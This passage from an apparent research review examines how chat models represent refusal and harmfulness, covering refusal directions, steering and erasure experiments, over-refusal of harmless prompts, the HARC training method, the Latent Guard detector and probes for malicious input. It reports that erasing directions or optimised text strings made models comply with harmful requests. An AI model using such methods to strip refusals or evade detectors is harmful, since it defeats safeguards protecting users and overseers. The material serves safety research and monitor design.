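$$\cos(h^{l}, \lambda) = \cos(h^{l}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos(h^{l}, \mu) = \cos(h^{l}_{-\lambda}, \mu)$$

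where $h^{l}_{-\mu}$ is the hidden state in a run during which researchers erase $\mu$ at each layer. Erasing one direction must leave the expression of the other as it was, all the way through the network.

With this requirement added, the search still found several directions that affected refusal more than random ones did, though each new direction was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several of these directions together had a larger effect than erasing one, as expected if they belonged to separate mechanisms. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers had no more effect than erasing one.

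This is fairly good evidence that refusal does not depend on one direction alone, but it has gaps. All the searches aimed at the same example replies, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Two directions could also pass the test and still depend on each other through a third that nobody measured. And an optimiser may find directions that can change refusal but play no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. To address this last problem, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for strings of text that lowered the hidden state's component along one of the new directions. They found some, which shows that text alone can move the hidden state along that direction. With these strings, the model complied with 36 percent of harmful requests. But the search also rewarded compliance directly, so the change along the direction may not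 have caused the compliance.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 groups of prompts. Seven groups concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. The other four contain requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat it as a person, incomplete requests and questions with no determinate answer. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

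The cosines between the 11 directions in Gemma ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The table shows five of the groups.

| | General harm | Crime | Advice | Beyond abilities | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Crime | 0.73 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Advice | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Beyond abilities | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1 |

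Directions from separate samples of the same group had average cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between groups. The safety groups' directions were more similar to one another than to those of the other four groups, even when the safety prompts came from different collections.

It is harder to tell how much of the similarity between the directions comes from refusal. Joad and colleagues subtracted the average for the same set of harmless prompts for nearly every group, and this alone makes the directions similar. If three group averages are equally far apart, the directions from one to the other two are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5. The typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 could therefore arise even if two groups had nothing in common except their difference from the harmless prompts.

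The directions might also reflect the topics of the prompts rather than the reasons for refusing. To check this, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite each group's prompts to keep their topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When safety prompts were rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited a lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects of the intended kind, and two had none. The reason for refusing therefore seems to affect the directions, but not reliably.

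A direction can also be computed from harmless prompts alone, by comparing those the model wrongly refused with those it answered. This direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual difference-in-means direction, which separates refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Both comparisons set refused prompts against answered ones, so a direction that represented only refusal should have appeared in both. Much of the usual difference in means may therefore represent harmfulness.

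### A shared control with different reasons

Under strong steering, the 11 directions were almost interchangeable. Joad and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that unsteered Gemma refused half of each set. Steering with any of the directions made it refuse at least 92 percent of each set. The researchers describe the directions as a single control knob that makes the model refuse more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones.

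Differences between directions are hard to see, though, when a model refuses almost everything. At a moderate strength, the direction for professional advice made Gemma refuse 98 percent of harmful prompts and 82 percent of harmless ones, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 92 percent and 38 percent. Joad and colleagues note that the curves differ at lower strengths and converge to near-identical results as strength increases.

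Steering along these directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, one model replied that it could not understand the question if steered along the direction for incomplete requests, and that it had no body if steered along the direction for requests beyond its abilities. All 25 of Gemma's replies under the second direction cited a lack of ability. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, which often gave safety reasons regardless of the direction.

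Erasing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Joad and colleagues erased a direction derived from safety refusals in Gemma, which had previously refused all the test prompts. Gemma still refused 34 to 45 percent of the prompts in the four groups unrelated to safety and 0 to 15 percent in the safety groups. In a pooled test of harmful and other refused prompts, erasing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14 percent of Gemma's refusals.

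The two formulas roughly predict this contrast between steering and erasure if each direction has only a moderate cosine with a common one. At a cosine of 0.5, doubling the steering strength gives the same effect along the common direction, but erasure removes only a quarter of the common component. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 groups should do better, because averaging weakens whatever is specific to each group. In the appendix of Joad and colleagues, erasing directions from plain mixtures stopped an average of 27 to 46 percent of refusals. They report 70 to 87 percent for such a direction, but the appendix lists those figures under other choices of prompts. In Qwen, the result for one type of mixture ranged from 17 to 64 percent over five samples. A common component probably exists, but the mixtures did not isolate it reliably.

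### Sparse autoencoders

To see what the 11 directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, $z_j$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all the $z_j$ are zero for any given token. Researchers call the components features or latents. A feature for French, for example, would be active in French text and zero elsewhere. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, but name them after training by looking at the texts that activate them most.

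Joad and colleagues ranked the 16,384 autoencoder features at each layer of Gemma by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the average direction of a few top-ranked features again made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects.

Joad and colleagues then listed the top 1,000 features for each kind of refusal. Across the three layers they examined, any two lists shared between 731 and 977 features. They conclude that refusal has a small reusable core, plus a longer tail of features that appear in only one or a few kinds. Their count of features shared by all 11 lists, 878 to 893 depending on the layer, can't be right, because some pairs of lists share fewer than 800. Lists this long may also include many features that barely differ between refused and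 answered prompts, which would inflate the overlap.

Judging by their names, several widely shared features respond to requests for illicit content or disinformation, while more specialised ones respond to requests for stock tips or audio transcription. These names describe the request rather than the act of refusing. They are also uncertain, because GPT-4 assigned them and sometimes named the same feature differently depending on the prompts it saw. It named one feature "Commissioned public-harm communications" when shown the combined prompts and "Unsupported modality request" when shown prompts beyond the model's abilities. The feature may respond to both kinds of request, or both names may be wrong.

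### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Matched prompts avoid some of these problems. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts written in sets of four. A set might contain a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, and a request for a real person's private number, which it should refuse for safety. Each of these two requests is paired with a nearly identical one that the model can answer.

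The main analysis used 213 of these quadruples and six models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and three copies that Son and colleagues had trained further on both kinds of refusal. Only three of the six models are therefore independent, but the main results on how the two kinds overlap also held in two more recent models. In every quadruple, all six models refused both problematic prompts and answered both counterparts. This clearly separates refused from answered prompts but leaves out borderline requests.

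For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the hidden states of the answerable prompts from those of the refused ones. The cosine similarity between the two resulting directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and half of the way through the network. The answerable prompts of the two kinds resemble each other, so the 60-degree effect could contribute here too, but that would explain a cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

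They also measured how much of each direction lay along the line halfway between the two. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part, at right angles to it, a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These figures contain no new information, because they follow from the cosine between the two directions:

$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2}} \qquad\qquad \text{specific} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}}$$

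Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared part of 0.71 by this measure, so 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds.

A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 81 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component. The knowledge probe may also have learned an easier cue, such as an invented name, which doesn't help it recognise a request about a real person. Its 95 to 96 percent accuracy on knowledge refusals fits this explanation.

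Son and colleagues interpreted the directions by applying the model's final step, which converts hidden states into word probabilities, to them. In the tuned Llama model, the shared direction raised the probabilities of "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two kinds separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Because this difference became large only in the last layers, they propose that a model selects refusal first and the grounds for it afterward.

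The evidence that refusal has shared and specific parts is stronger than the evidence for this order of events. The asymmetry between the probes was already present in early layers, so the two kinds of refusal differ from early on. Hidden states near the end of the network also encode the words the model is about to produce, so the late difference may concern how the model phrases the refusal rather than how it decides on the grounds for refusing. Son and colleagues found the same late rise when they took the reference direction from other layers, but they did not correct for the size of the differences between hidden states, which can grow as layers add to the running sum.

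### How one direction can control several kinds of refusal

A small example shows how these findings can fit together. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The model refuses whenever the first is above 1.5, and the other two affect only the reason it gives. A harmful request produces (3, 4, 0), a question the model cannot answer produces (3, 0, 4), and an ordinary request produces (0, 0, 0). The directions from the ordinary request to the two kinds of refusal have a cosine of only 0.36, even though the same number triggers both.

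| Intervention | Before | After | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safety direction to ordinary request | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | Yes |
| Add knowledge direction to ordinary request | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 4) | Yes |
| Erase safety direction from harmful request | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | No |
| Erase safety direction from unanswerable question | (3, 0, 4) | (1.92, −1.44, 4) | Yes |
| Erase first axis from harmful request | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | No |
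| Erase first axis from unanswerable question | (3, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 4) | No |

Either direction can cause a refusal, but erasing the safety direction does not stop the model from refusing because it lacks knowledge. The first axis controls both kinds of refusal. A researcher who tested only that axis would find it necessary and sufficient for refusal, and would have no reason to suspect that the other two numbers mattered.

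Changing whether a model refuses by pushing its hidden states along one direction is weak evidence about how many dimensions are involved, as it would be for any behaviour with two outcomes. However many dimensions influence whether the model refuses or answers, some boundary separates the hidden states that lead to each, and a large enough push in one direction can cross it. Stopping refusals by erasing one direction is stronger evidence, because it works only if most of the routes to refusal depend on that direction. The results of Arditi and colleagues support this dependence for safety refusals. Those of Joad and colleagues support it less well for other kinds of refusal, and the independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues suggest additional routes.

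Steering is a poor test of whether a model's concept of refusal has persisted through further training. A refusal direction computed before that training might still make the model refuse, even if the model no longer distinguished dangerous requests from ones it merely could not answer. To detect that loss, researchers would need to recompute the directions for separate kinds of refusal and erase each one to see what it controls.

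## Evidence that harmfulness is encoded separately from refusal

A model that answers a dangerous request may have failed to register the danger, or may have registered it and still not refused. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of safety tests that present requests in encoded form, points out that the first failure calls for more or better safety data and the second for a repair to how the model uses the information. Refusal rates don't show which failure occurred. The researchers tried to distinguish the two with a probe but withdrew the result because it was only a correlation.

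The most detailed evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B.

### Requests that the models handle wrongly

A well-behaved assistant refuses nearly all harmful requests and few others, so Zhao and colleagues concentrated on the exceptions. They took plainly harmful requests that the models refused from two public collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. For harmful requests that the models accepted, they also needed Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 classes of risk, including some that models often accept. The harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, whose prompts use alarming words in harmless ways. For example, Llama-3 refused to explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company".

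At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless ones, which gave two centres. They then scored each exception by which centre it was closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

A positive score groups the request with the refused harmful ones, and a negative score groups it with the accepted harmless ones. For example, if the refused harmful centre is (4, 3) and the accepted harmless centre is (5, 0), a hidden state of (12, 5) scores 0.969 − 0.923 = +0.046 and counts as refused harmful. A hidden state of (24, 7) scores 0.936 − 0.960 = −0.024 and counts as accepted harmless, although the two states are only about 6 degrees apart.

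Zhao and colleagues calculated these scores at the last token of the instruction and at the last token before the reply, using separate centres for each position. The exceptions' average scores placed them as follows.

| Request | Last instruction token | Last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | With refused harmful | With accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | With accepted harmless | With refused harmful |

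At the last instruction token, the requests grouped mainly by harmfulness in all three models and across the layers. At the last token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused. This pattern appeared in early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also tried the neighbouring token positions, but both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last instruction token.

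They set the boundary between the groups at zero but acknowledge that the best boundary may be elsewhere because the groups overlap. The reversal does not depend on this choice, because the accepted harmful requests score higher than the refused harmless ones at the instruction token and lower at the later token, wherever the boundary is set.

The sources of the requests are a more serious problem. The harmless centre included XSTest prompts that the model had answered, so the refused XSTest prompts may have been close to it only because their style was similar. The accepted harmful requests also came from different mixtures of collections at the two token positions. Without the post-instruction tokens, the models accept many requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so examples for the instruction token were easy to find. With the full template, the models refuse almost all of these requests,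 so examples for the later token had to come largely from Sorry-Bench. Some of the apparent movement of accepted harmful requests could therefore be due to the change in collections.

This can't easily explain the other half of the reversal, in which refused XSTest prompts move from the harmless centre to the refused one. For Llama-2, Zhao and colleagues also compared each request's two scores, averaged over layers. Refused harmless requests scored low for harmfulness, while many, but not all, accepted harmful requests scored above zero.

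### The angle between the two directions

Zhao and colleagues computed both directions as differences in means, one at each position:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{inst}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{inst}}_{\text{harmless}} \qquad\qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{\text{post}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\text{post}}_{\text{accepted}}$$

The two subtractions use largely overlapping texts, even though their formulas suggest different contrasts. The harmful requests in the first were mainly ones that the model refused, from the same collections as the refused requests in the second. The harmless requests were ones it accepted. The two directions therefore differ mostly in the token at which the researchers read the hidden state. Whether the name "harmfulness" is justified depends on the exceptions, where harmfulness and refusal don't coincide, and on the effects of steering.

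On Llama-2, the average cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this is low by comparing it with the cosine between the refusal direction and the hidden states of new requests, which averaged 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for accepted ones. These values are not quite comparable, because the reference values involve whole hidden states and the 0.1 involves two differences between averages. The 0.1 is also about six times the typical value for random vectors in a space as large as Llama-2's, so the directions have a little in common. A low cosine is weak evidence of two concepts when the directions come from different tokens, because a model could encode the same information along one direction at the instruction and along another at the formatting tokens.

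Other studies have found similarly small overlaps. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found weak similarity in conversations of several turns and describes the two representations as "partially distinct". In that study, directions from the instruction tokens also separated harmful from harmless conversations more consistently than directions from the later tokens did.

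One result fits less well with the view that harmfulness and refusal are encoded separately. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute a refusal direction, then compared how requests scored along it at layer 11. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused had scores that overlapped with those of requests it had answered. If the direction represented only refusal, the wrongly refused requests should have scored like other refused requests. The direction did influence refusal, since erasing it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent. A direction that mixes harmfulness with refusal would explain both findings.

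### The reply inversion task

Steering ordinary requests doesn't distinguish the two directions well, because both can make a model refuse. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, Llama-3 refused up to 94 percent of them, compared with 100 percent for the refusal direction. The gap was much larger in Llama-2 and Qwen2. To tell the directions apart, they used the question about harm described earlier, where the two should have opposite effects.

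In the reply inversion test, the prompt contains "User wants to", an instruction such as "kill the lights in my room", and the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model is instructed to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. If steering makes the model judge this harmless instruction harmful, the answer should change from "No" to "Certainly". If steering only makes refusal words such as "No" more likely, the answer should stay "No".

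In Qwen2, the two directions had the following typical effects.

| Instruction | Steering | Unsteered answer | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | No | No |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | No | Certainly |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Certainly | Certainly |

This result is stronger evidence than the angle between the directions. Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism, and two directions at a small angle can have different effects if later layers respond to the part that differs. If the harmfulness and refusal directions were two imperfect measurements of the same signal, adding either one should have moved the answer the same way. Because the task's question is about harm, the result also gives some support to the name "harmfulness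 direction".

The two interventions also differed in which tokens they changed. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to the whole input, including the formatting tokens from which the model predicts its first word. They attribute this difference to refusal forming late, which agrees with their other results. Even so, the harmfulness intervention acted only on the description of the request, while the refusal intervention also acted directly on the choice of answer.

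Steering the model away from refusal on harmless instructions also had an odd effect. The model tended to answer "Certainly", which in this task means that turning off a light could cause harm. A direction that represented the decision to decline should not have had this effect, because answering "No" to this question isn't a refusal. The refusal direction seems at least partly to favour negative opening words over affirmative ones. Zhao and colleagues accept something close to this when they call it a surface-level signal.

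They found consistent results with two other wordings and with Llama-3, but they had to adapt the question to the model because the models sometimes responded to the original instruction instead. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that later attempts to reproduce the effect of harmfulness steering in other models succeeded in Qwen2.5-14B but failed in Llama-3.1-8B once researchers added a random-direction control.

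The harmfulness direction might instead represent dangerous topics. Adding "weapons" to the representation of a harmless request might lead the model to answer that the request could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues' results for separate categories of risk suggest that the direction is partly specific to a topic. They steered requests about hate, harassment and violence away from harmfulness in Qwen2 and counted how often the answer became "No". It became "No" every time with the direction from that same category, 52 percent of the time with the average over all categories, and 32 percent of the time with the direction from political campaigning. But the direction from adult content also worked every time, so the effect isn't limited to a single topic.

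The angles between categories support the same conclusion. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those of other categories, while the refusal direction for the same requests averaged 0.89. If Zhao and colleagues used one harmless average for every category, that alone could produce a cosine of about 0.5, as it could for the kinds of refusal. So 0.6 is only modest evidence for a general concept of harm. These models may represent several overlapping kinds of danger rather than a single quantity that rises with every kind.

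### Separation by layer and model family

An average cosine can hide large differences between layers. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and compared them layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and separated in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, their cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, rising modestly in the middle and more sharply at the end.

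This may help explain why harmfulness steering caused so many more refusals in Llama-3 than in Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues got their best result in Llama-3 at layer 9. In the closely related Llama-3.1, that layer is near the point where harmfulness and refusal are most alike. Some of the 94 percent may therefore have come from adding refusal directly, rather than from the model refusing because it represented the request as harmful. This remains a guess, because Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are not identical.

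Chua and colleagues also looked for the two concepts during the reply, by averaging hidden states over its first 32 tokens. For harmfulness they subtracted the average for harmless replies from the average for harmful ones, and for refusal they subtracted the average for harmful replies from the average for refusals. They then looked for layers where the two concepts were distinct but each kept a similar direction in the prompt and in the reply. With $a$ and $r$ for the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt, and $a'$ and $r'$ for those in the reply, the score for a layer was

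$$\text{score} = (1 - |\cos(a, r)|)\,(1 - |\cos(a', r')|)\;|\cos(a, a')|\;|\cos(r, r')|$$

They applied this to five families of chat models: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. They report that, at each model's highest-scoring layer, the two concepts were separate during the reply and each concept's direction was similar before and during the reply. Separation in the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues had studied, varied more. It was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weakest in Mistral and Qwen.

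This is less of a replication than it seems, because the score favors the pattern that Chua and colleagues then report. A model whose concepts separated at only one layer by chance would still have a best layer. Their findings for Qwen are also hard to reconcile. In the comparison of five families, Qwen is among the models that separate the concepts better in the reply than in the prompt. In the detailed analysis, however, Qwen's cosines are low in the prompt and high in the reply (0.42 at layer 12 and 0.69 at layer 27), and Chua and colleagues describe the reply as close to having one shared axis.

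Those reply cosines are more striking than they look, because both subtractions contain the average for harmful replies, but with opposite signs. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5. A cosine of +0.69 means that the step from harmless to harmful replies and the step from harmful replies to refusals are only about 46 degrees apart. In Qwen's replies, the directions for harmfulness and refusal therefore overlap a good deal but are not the same.

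### Training the two directions to respond together

Chua and colleagues reasoned that if harmfulness and refusal can come apart, training a model to activate both on harmful input should make it refuse more reliably. Their method, HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling), adds a penalty for each harmful prompt:

$$L = \max(0,\; 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; 0.5 - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the hidden state at the last instruction token, and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ is the cosine between the refusal direction and the hidden state at the last token before the reply. The penalty is zero once both reach 0.5. For harmless prompts, a similar penalty discourages positive values of either. HARC also applies these penalties during the reply, trains the model on example refusals, and discourages changes to its replies to harmless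 prompts.

Chua and colleagues tested the result on four kinds of manipulated prompt. A judge model rated each reply for harmful compliance, and the researchers rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1. The table gives values before and after training.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, CoCoNot | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 0.668 → 0.670 |
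| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 0.714 → 0.717 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 0.793 → 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 0.798 → 0.785 |

After the training, all four models complied with harmful requests much less often. The two smaller models also mostly refused fewer harmless requests, so the training did more than make them refuse everything. The two larger models refused more harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-72B refused over five times as many harmless requests from CoCoNot as before.

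The coupling penalties contributed to the improvement. When Chua and colleagues trained the smaller models without them but kept the rest of the method, average harmful compliance on three of the four kinds of prompt was 0.233 for Llama and 0.400 for Qwen, compared with 0.120 and 0.173 for the full method. Their ablations didn't replace the two directions with other pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depended on these particular directions. The penalties also raise both quantities on harmful prompts without making one depend on the other. HARC shows that the directions are useful targets for training. This is some evidence that they matter to the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that they represent two separate concepts.

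### A detector built from the harmfulness score

If a model registers harm even when it fails to refuse, developers could read that signal and block the request themselves. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard. It averages the clustering score at the last instruction token over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} s^{l}(h^{l}_{\text{inst}})$$

A positive value means harmful and a negative one harmless. The centres were computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The detector doesn't need a second model because the assistant already computes the hidden states.

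Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The tests used each assistant's mistakes: manipulated prompts it had answered, harmless requests it had refused and harmful requests it had accepted. Each cell below gives the percentage that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the figure for Llama Guard 3.

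| Assistant | Added strings | Persuasion | Templates | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 100 / 100 | 41.6 / 0 | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 84.4 | 93.9 / 45.5 |
| Llama-3 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 100 / 50.0 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 59.3 / 37.3 |
| Qwen2 | 100 / 97.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 | 53.5 / 91.4 | 91.6 / 50.0 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 cells and tied in one. It lost by fairly small margins on added strings for Llama-3 and on accepted harmful requests for Qwen2. Its worst loss was on templates for Qwen2, where it detected 53.5 percent of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 detected 91.4 percent.

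The comparison favours Latent Guard in that its examples could come from the same collections as the test requests. XSTest supplied the harmless-but-refused tests and could also supply harmless examples, while Sorry-Bench supplied the harmful-but-accepted tests and could also supply refused requests as harmful examples. Zhao and colleagues kept the test requests themselves out of the examples, but the detector was still exposed to the style of each collection.

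Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar collections. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, it flagged 34.0 percent of unsafe texts with Qwen2 and 31.7 percent with Llama-3, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 47.2 percent. With Llama-2 it flagged 72.7 percent of unsafe texts but also 64.7 percent of safe ones, so it barely distinguished the two. The average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe texts was 54 percent for Latent Guard with Llama-2, 57 with Qwen2 and 58 with Llama-3, compared with 70 for Llama Guard 3 and 50 for guessing.

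Zhao and colleagues blame the narrow set of examples. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the detector based on Qwen2 at first recognised only 20 to 51 percent of the texts in each of eight harmful categories. After they added a few harmful examples from the dataset to the harmful centre, it recognised 83 to 95 percent. But moving the harmful centre towards the style of a dataset should make the detector flag more texts in that style, including harmless ones. The results cover only harmful texts, so they don't show how many harmless texts it would have flagged after the change.

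### Probes that learn the wording

Latent Guard's failures on new data fit a broader criticism of probes for malicious input. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that such probes mostly learn how harmful requests tend to be written. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token in seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new requests from the collections used in training. When trained on one harmful collection and tested on two others, they recognised between 0 and 43 percent of the harmful requests.

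A badly placed boundary could produce some of these figures even if the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but it doesn't explain all of them. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4 percent of harmless requests from Dolly but only 0.5 percent of harmful requests from HarmBench. Its harmful training examples were questions from ForbiddenQuestions, while its harmless ones came from Alpaca, which consists largely of commands, so the probe may have learned to recognise questions rather than harmfulness.

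Like the user attributes in the dashboard conversations, harmfulness in these collections is easy to predict from the text alone. Simple word-count classifiers scored between 84 and 100 percent. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each request with harmless words but keep its structure, which turned "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". For a third version, GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that probes classified correctly in each version. The correct label is "malicious" for the originals and "benign" for the other two versions.

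| Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes still classified roughly three quarters of the requests as malicious after the dangerous content was removed, but mostly stopped doing so once the phrasing changed as well. Vocabulary also affected the probes, which flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, such as one about how to kill a Python process. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all generalised badly, so choosing a different layer doesn't solve the problem.

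Wang and colleagues infer that the models have information about harmfulness that the probes fail to extract, because three of the models were right 96.5 to 100 percent of the time when asked directly whether a request was safe. But these questions used the original requests rather than the cleaned ones, and a model could judge the originals correctly by reacting to the same alarming words as the probes. Asking about cleaned requests such as "How to make a bread" would have been more informative.

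This criticism partly applies to Zhao and colleagues. Their contrast between AdvBench and mostly ordinary instructions has the same weakness, and Latent Guard's results on ToxicChat are what Wang and colleagues would predict. But Latent Guard correctly classified 78.5 to 100 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts that the assistants had refused, so trigger words alone can't determine its score. The harmless centre contained other XSTest prompts, which would have reduced the weight of those words. This suggests that researchers can remove a particular confound by including it on both sides of the contrast, but only if they anticipate it.

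Reply inversion is the better evidence against the objection about wording, because a direction that detected only AdvBench's phrasing would not obviously change the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. The direction may still combine phrasing, topic and harmfulness, with only part of it affecting the answer. Researchers could test this by computing the direction from pairs like the bomb and bread requests, which keep the phrasing constant, and repeating the task with it.

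### Asking the model to classify first

Training on more varied data helps a probe generalise, and changing the prompt also helps in some models. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on all but one of 13 collections and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each collection. The collections included harmful requests, manipulated prompts and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an input to redirect the model. David and Fomin measured AUC, the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. AUC measures how well a probe ranks inputs, so it doesn't depend on a threshold for classifying them as malicious.

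Their ordinary probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 81 on HarmBench. Wang and colleagues had reported that probes on the same model recognised at most 29 percent of the harmful requests in that collection. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that much of the earlier probes' failure came from narrow training data and a badly placed decision boundary.

David and Fomin then added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUC by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already close to the maximum. On HarmBench, Llama's AUC rose from 81 to 91.

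The gain was almost as large when the instruction named the classes only "A" and "B" (3.6 points in Llama and 2.7 in Gemma), which gave the model no stated reason to consider harm. Off-topic text of similar length made almost no difference in Llama, though it did help in Gemma. David and Fomin therefore attribute the gain to the format of a classification task, and say they do not claim that the probe measures true harmfulness.

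Another test examined whether directions from separate collections have a common component. Without any added instruction, directions from some collections transferred to others with an AUC of 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen, where 1 is perfect. In Gemma, the AUC was 0.74 without the classification instruction and 0.93 with it. This is the best evidence against the view that such probes learn only quirks of individual collections. It is not yet evidence that the common component is harmfulness, because malicious inputs from different collections could also share vocabulary or style.

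### Whether the model believes that a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues call the averaged harmfulness score the model's "belief". They suggest that a model that accepts a high-scoring request still internally regards it as harmful. If they are right, this is important because the model has the relevant understanding and fails only to act on it.

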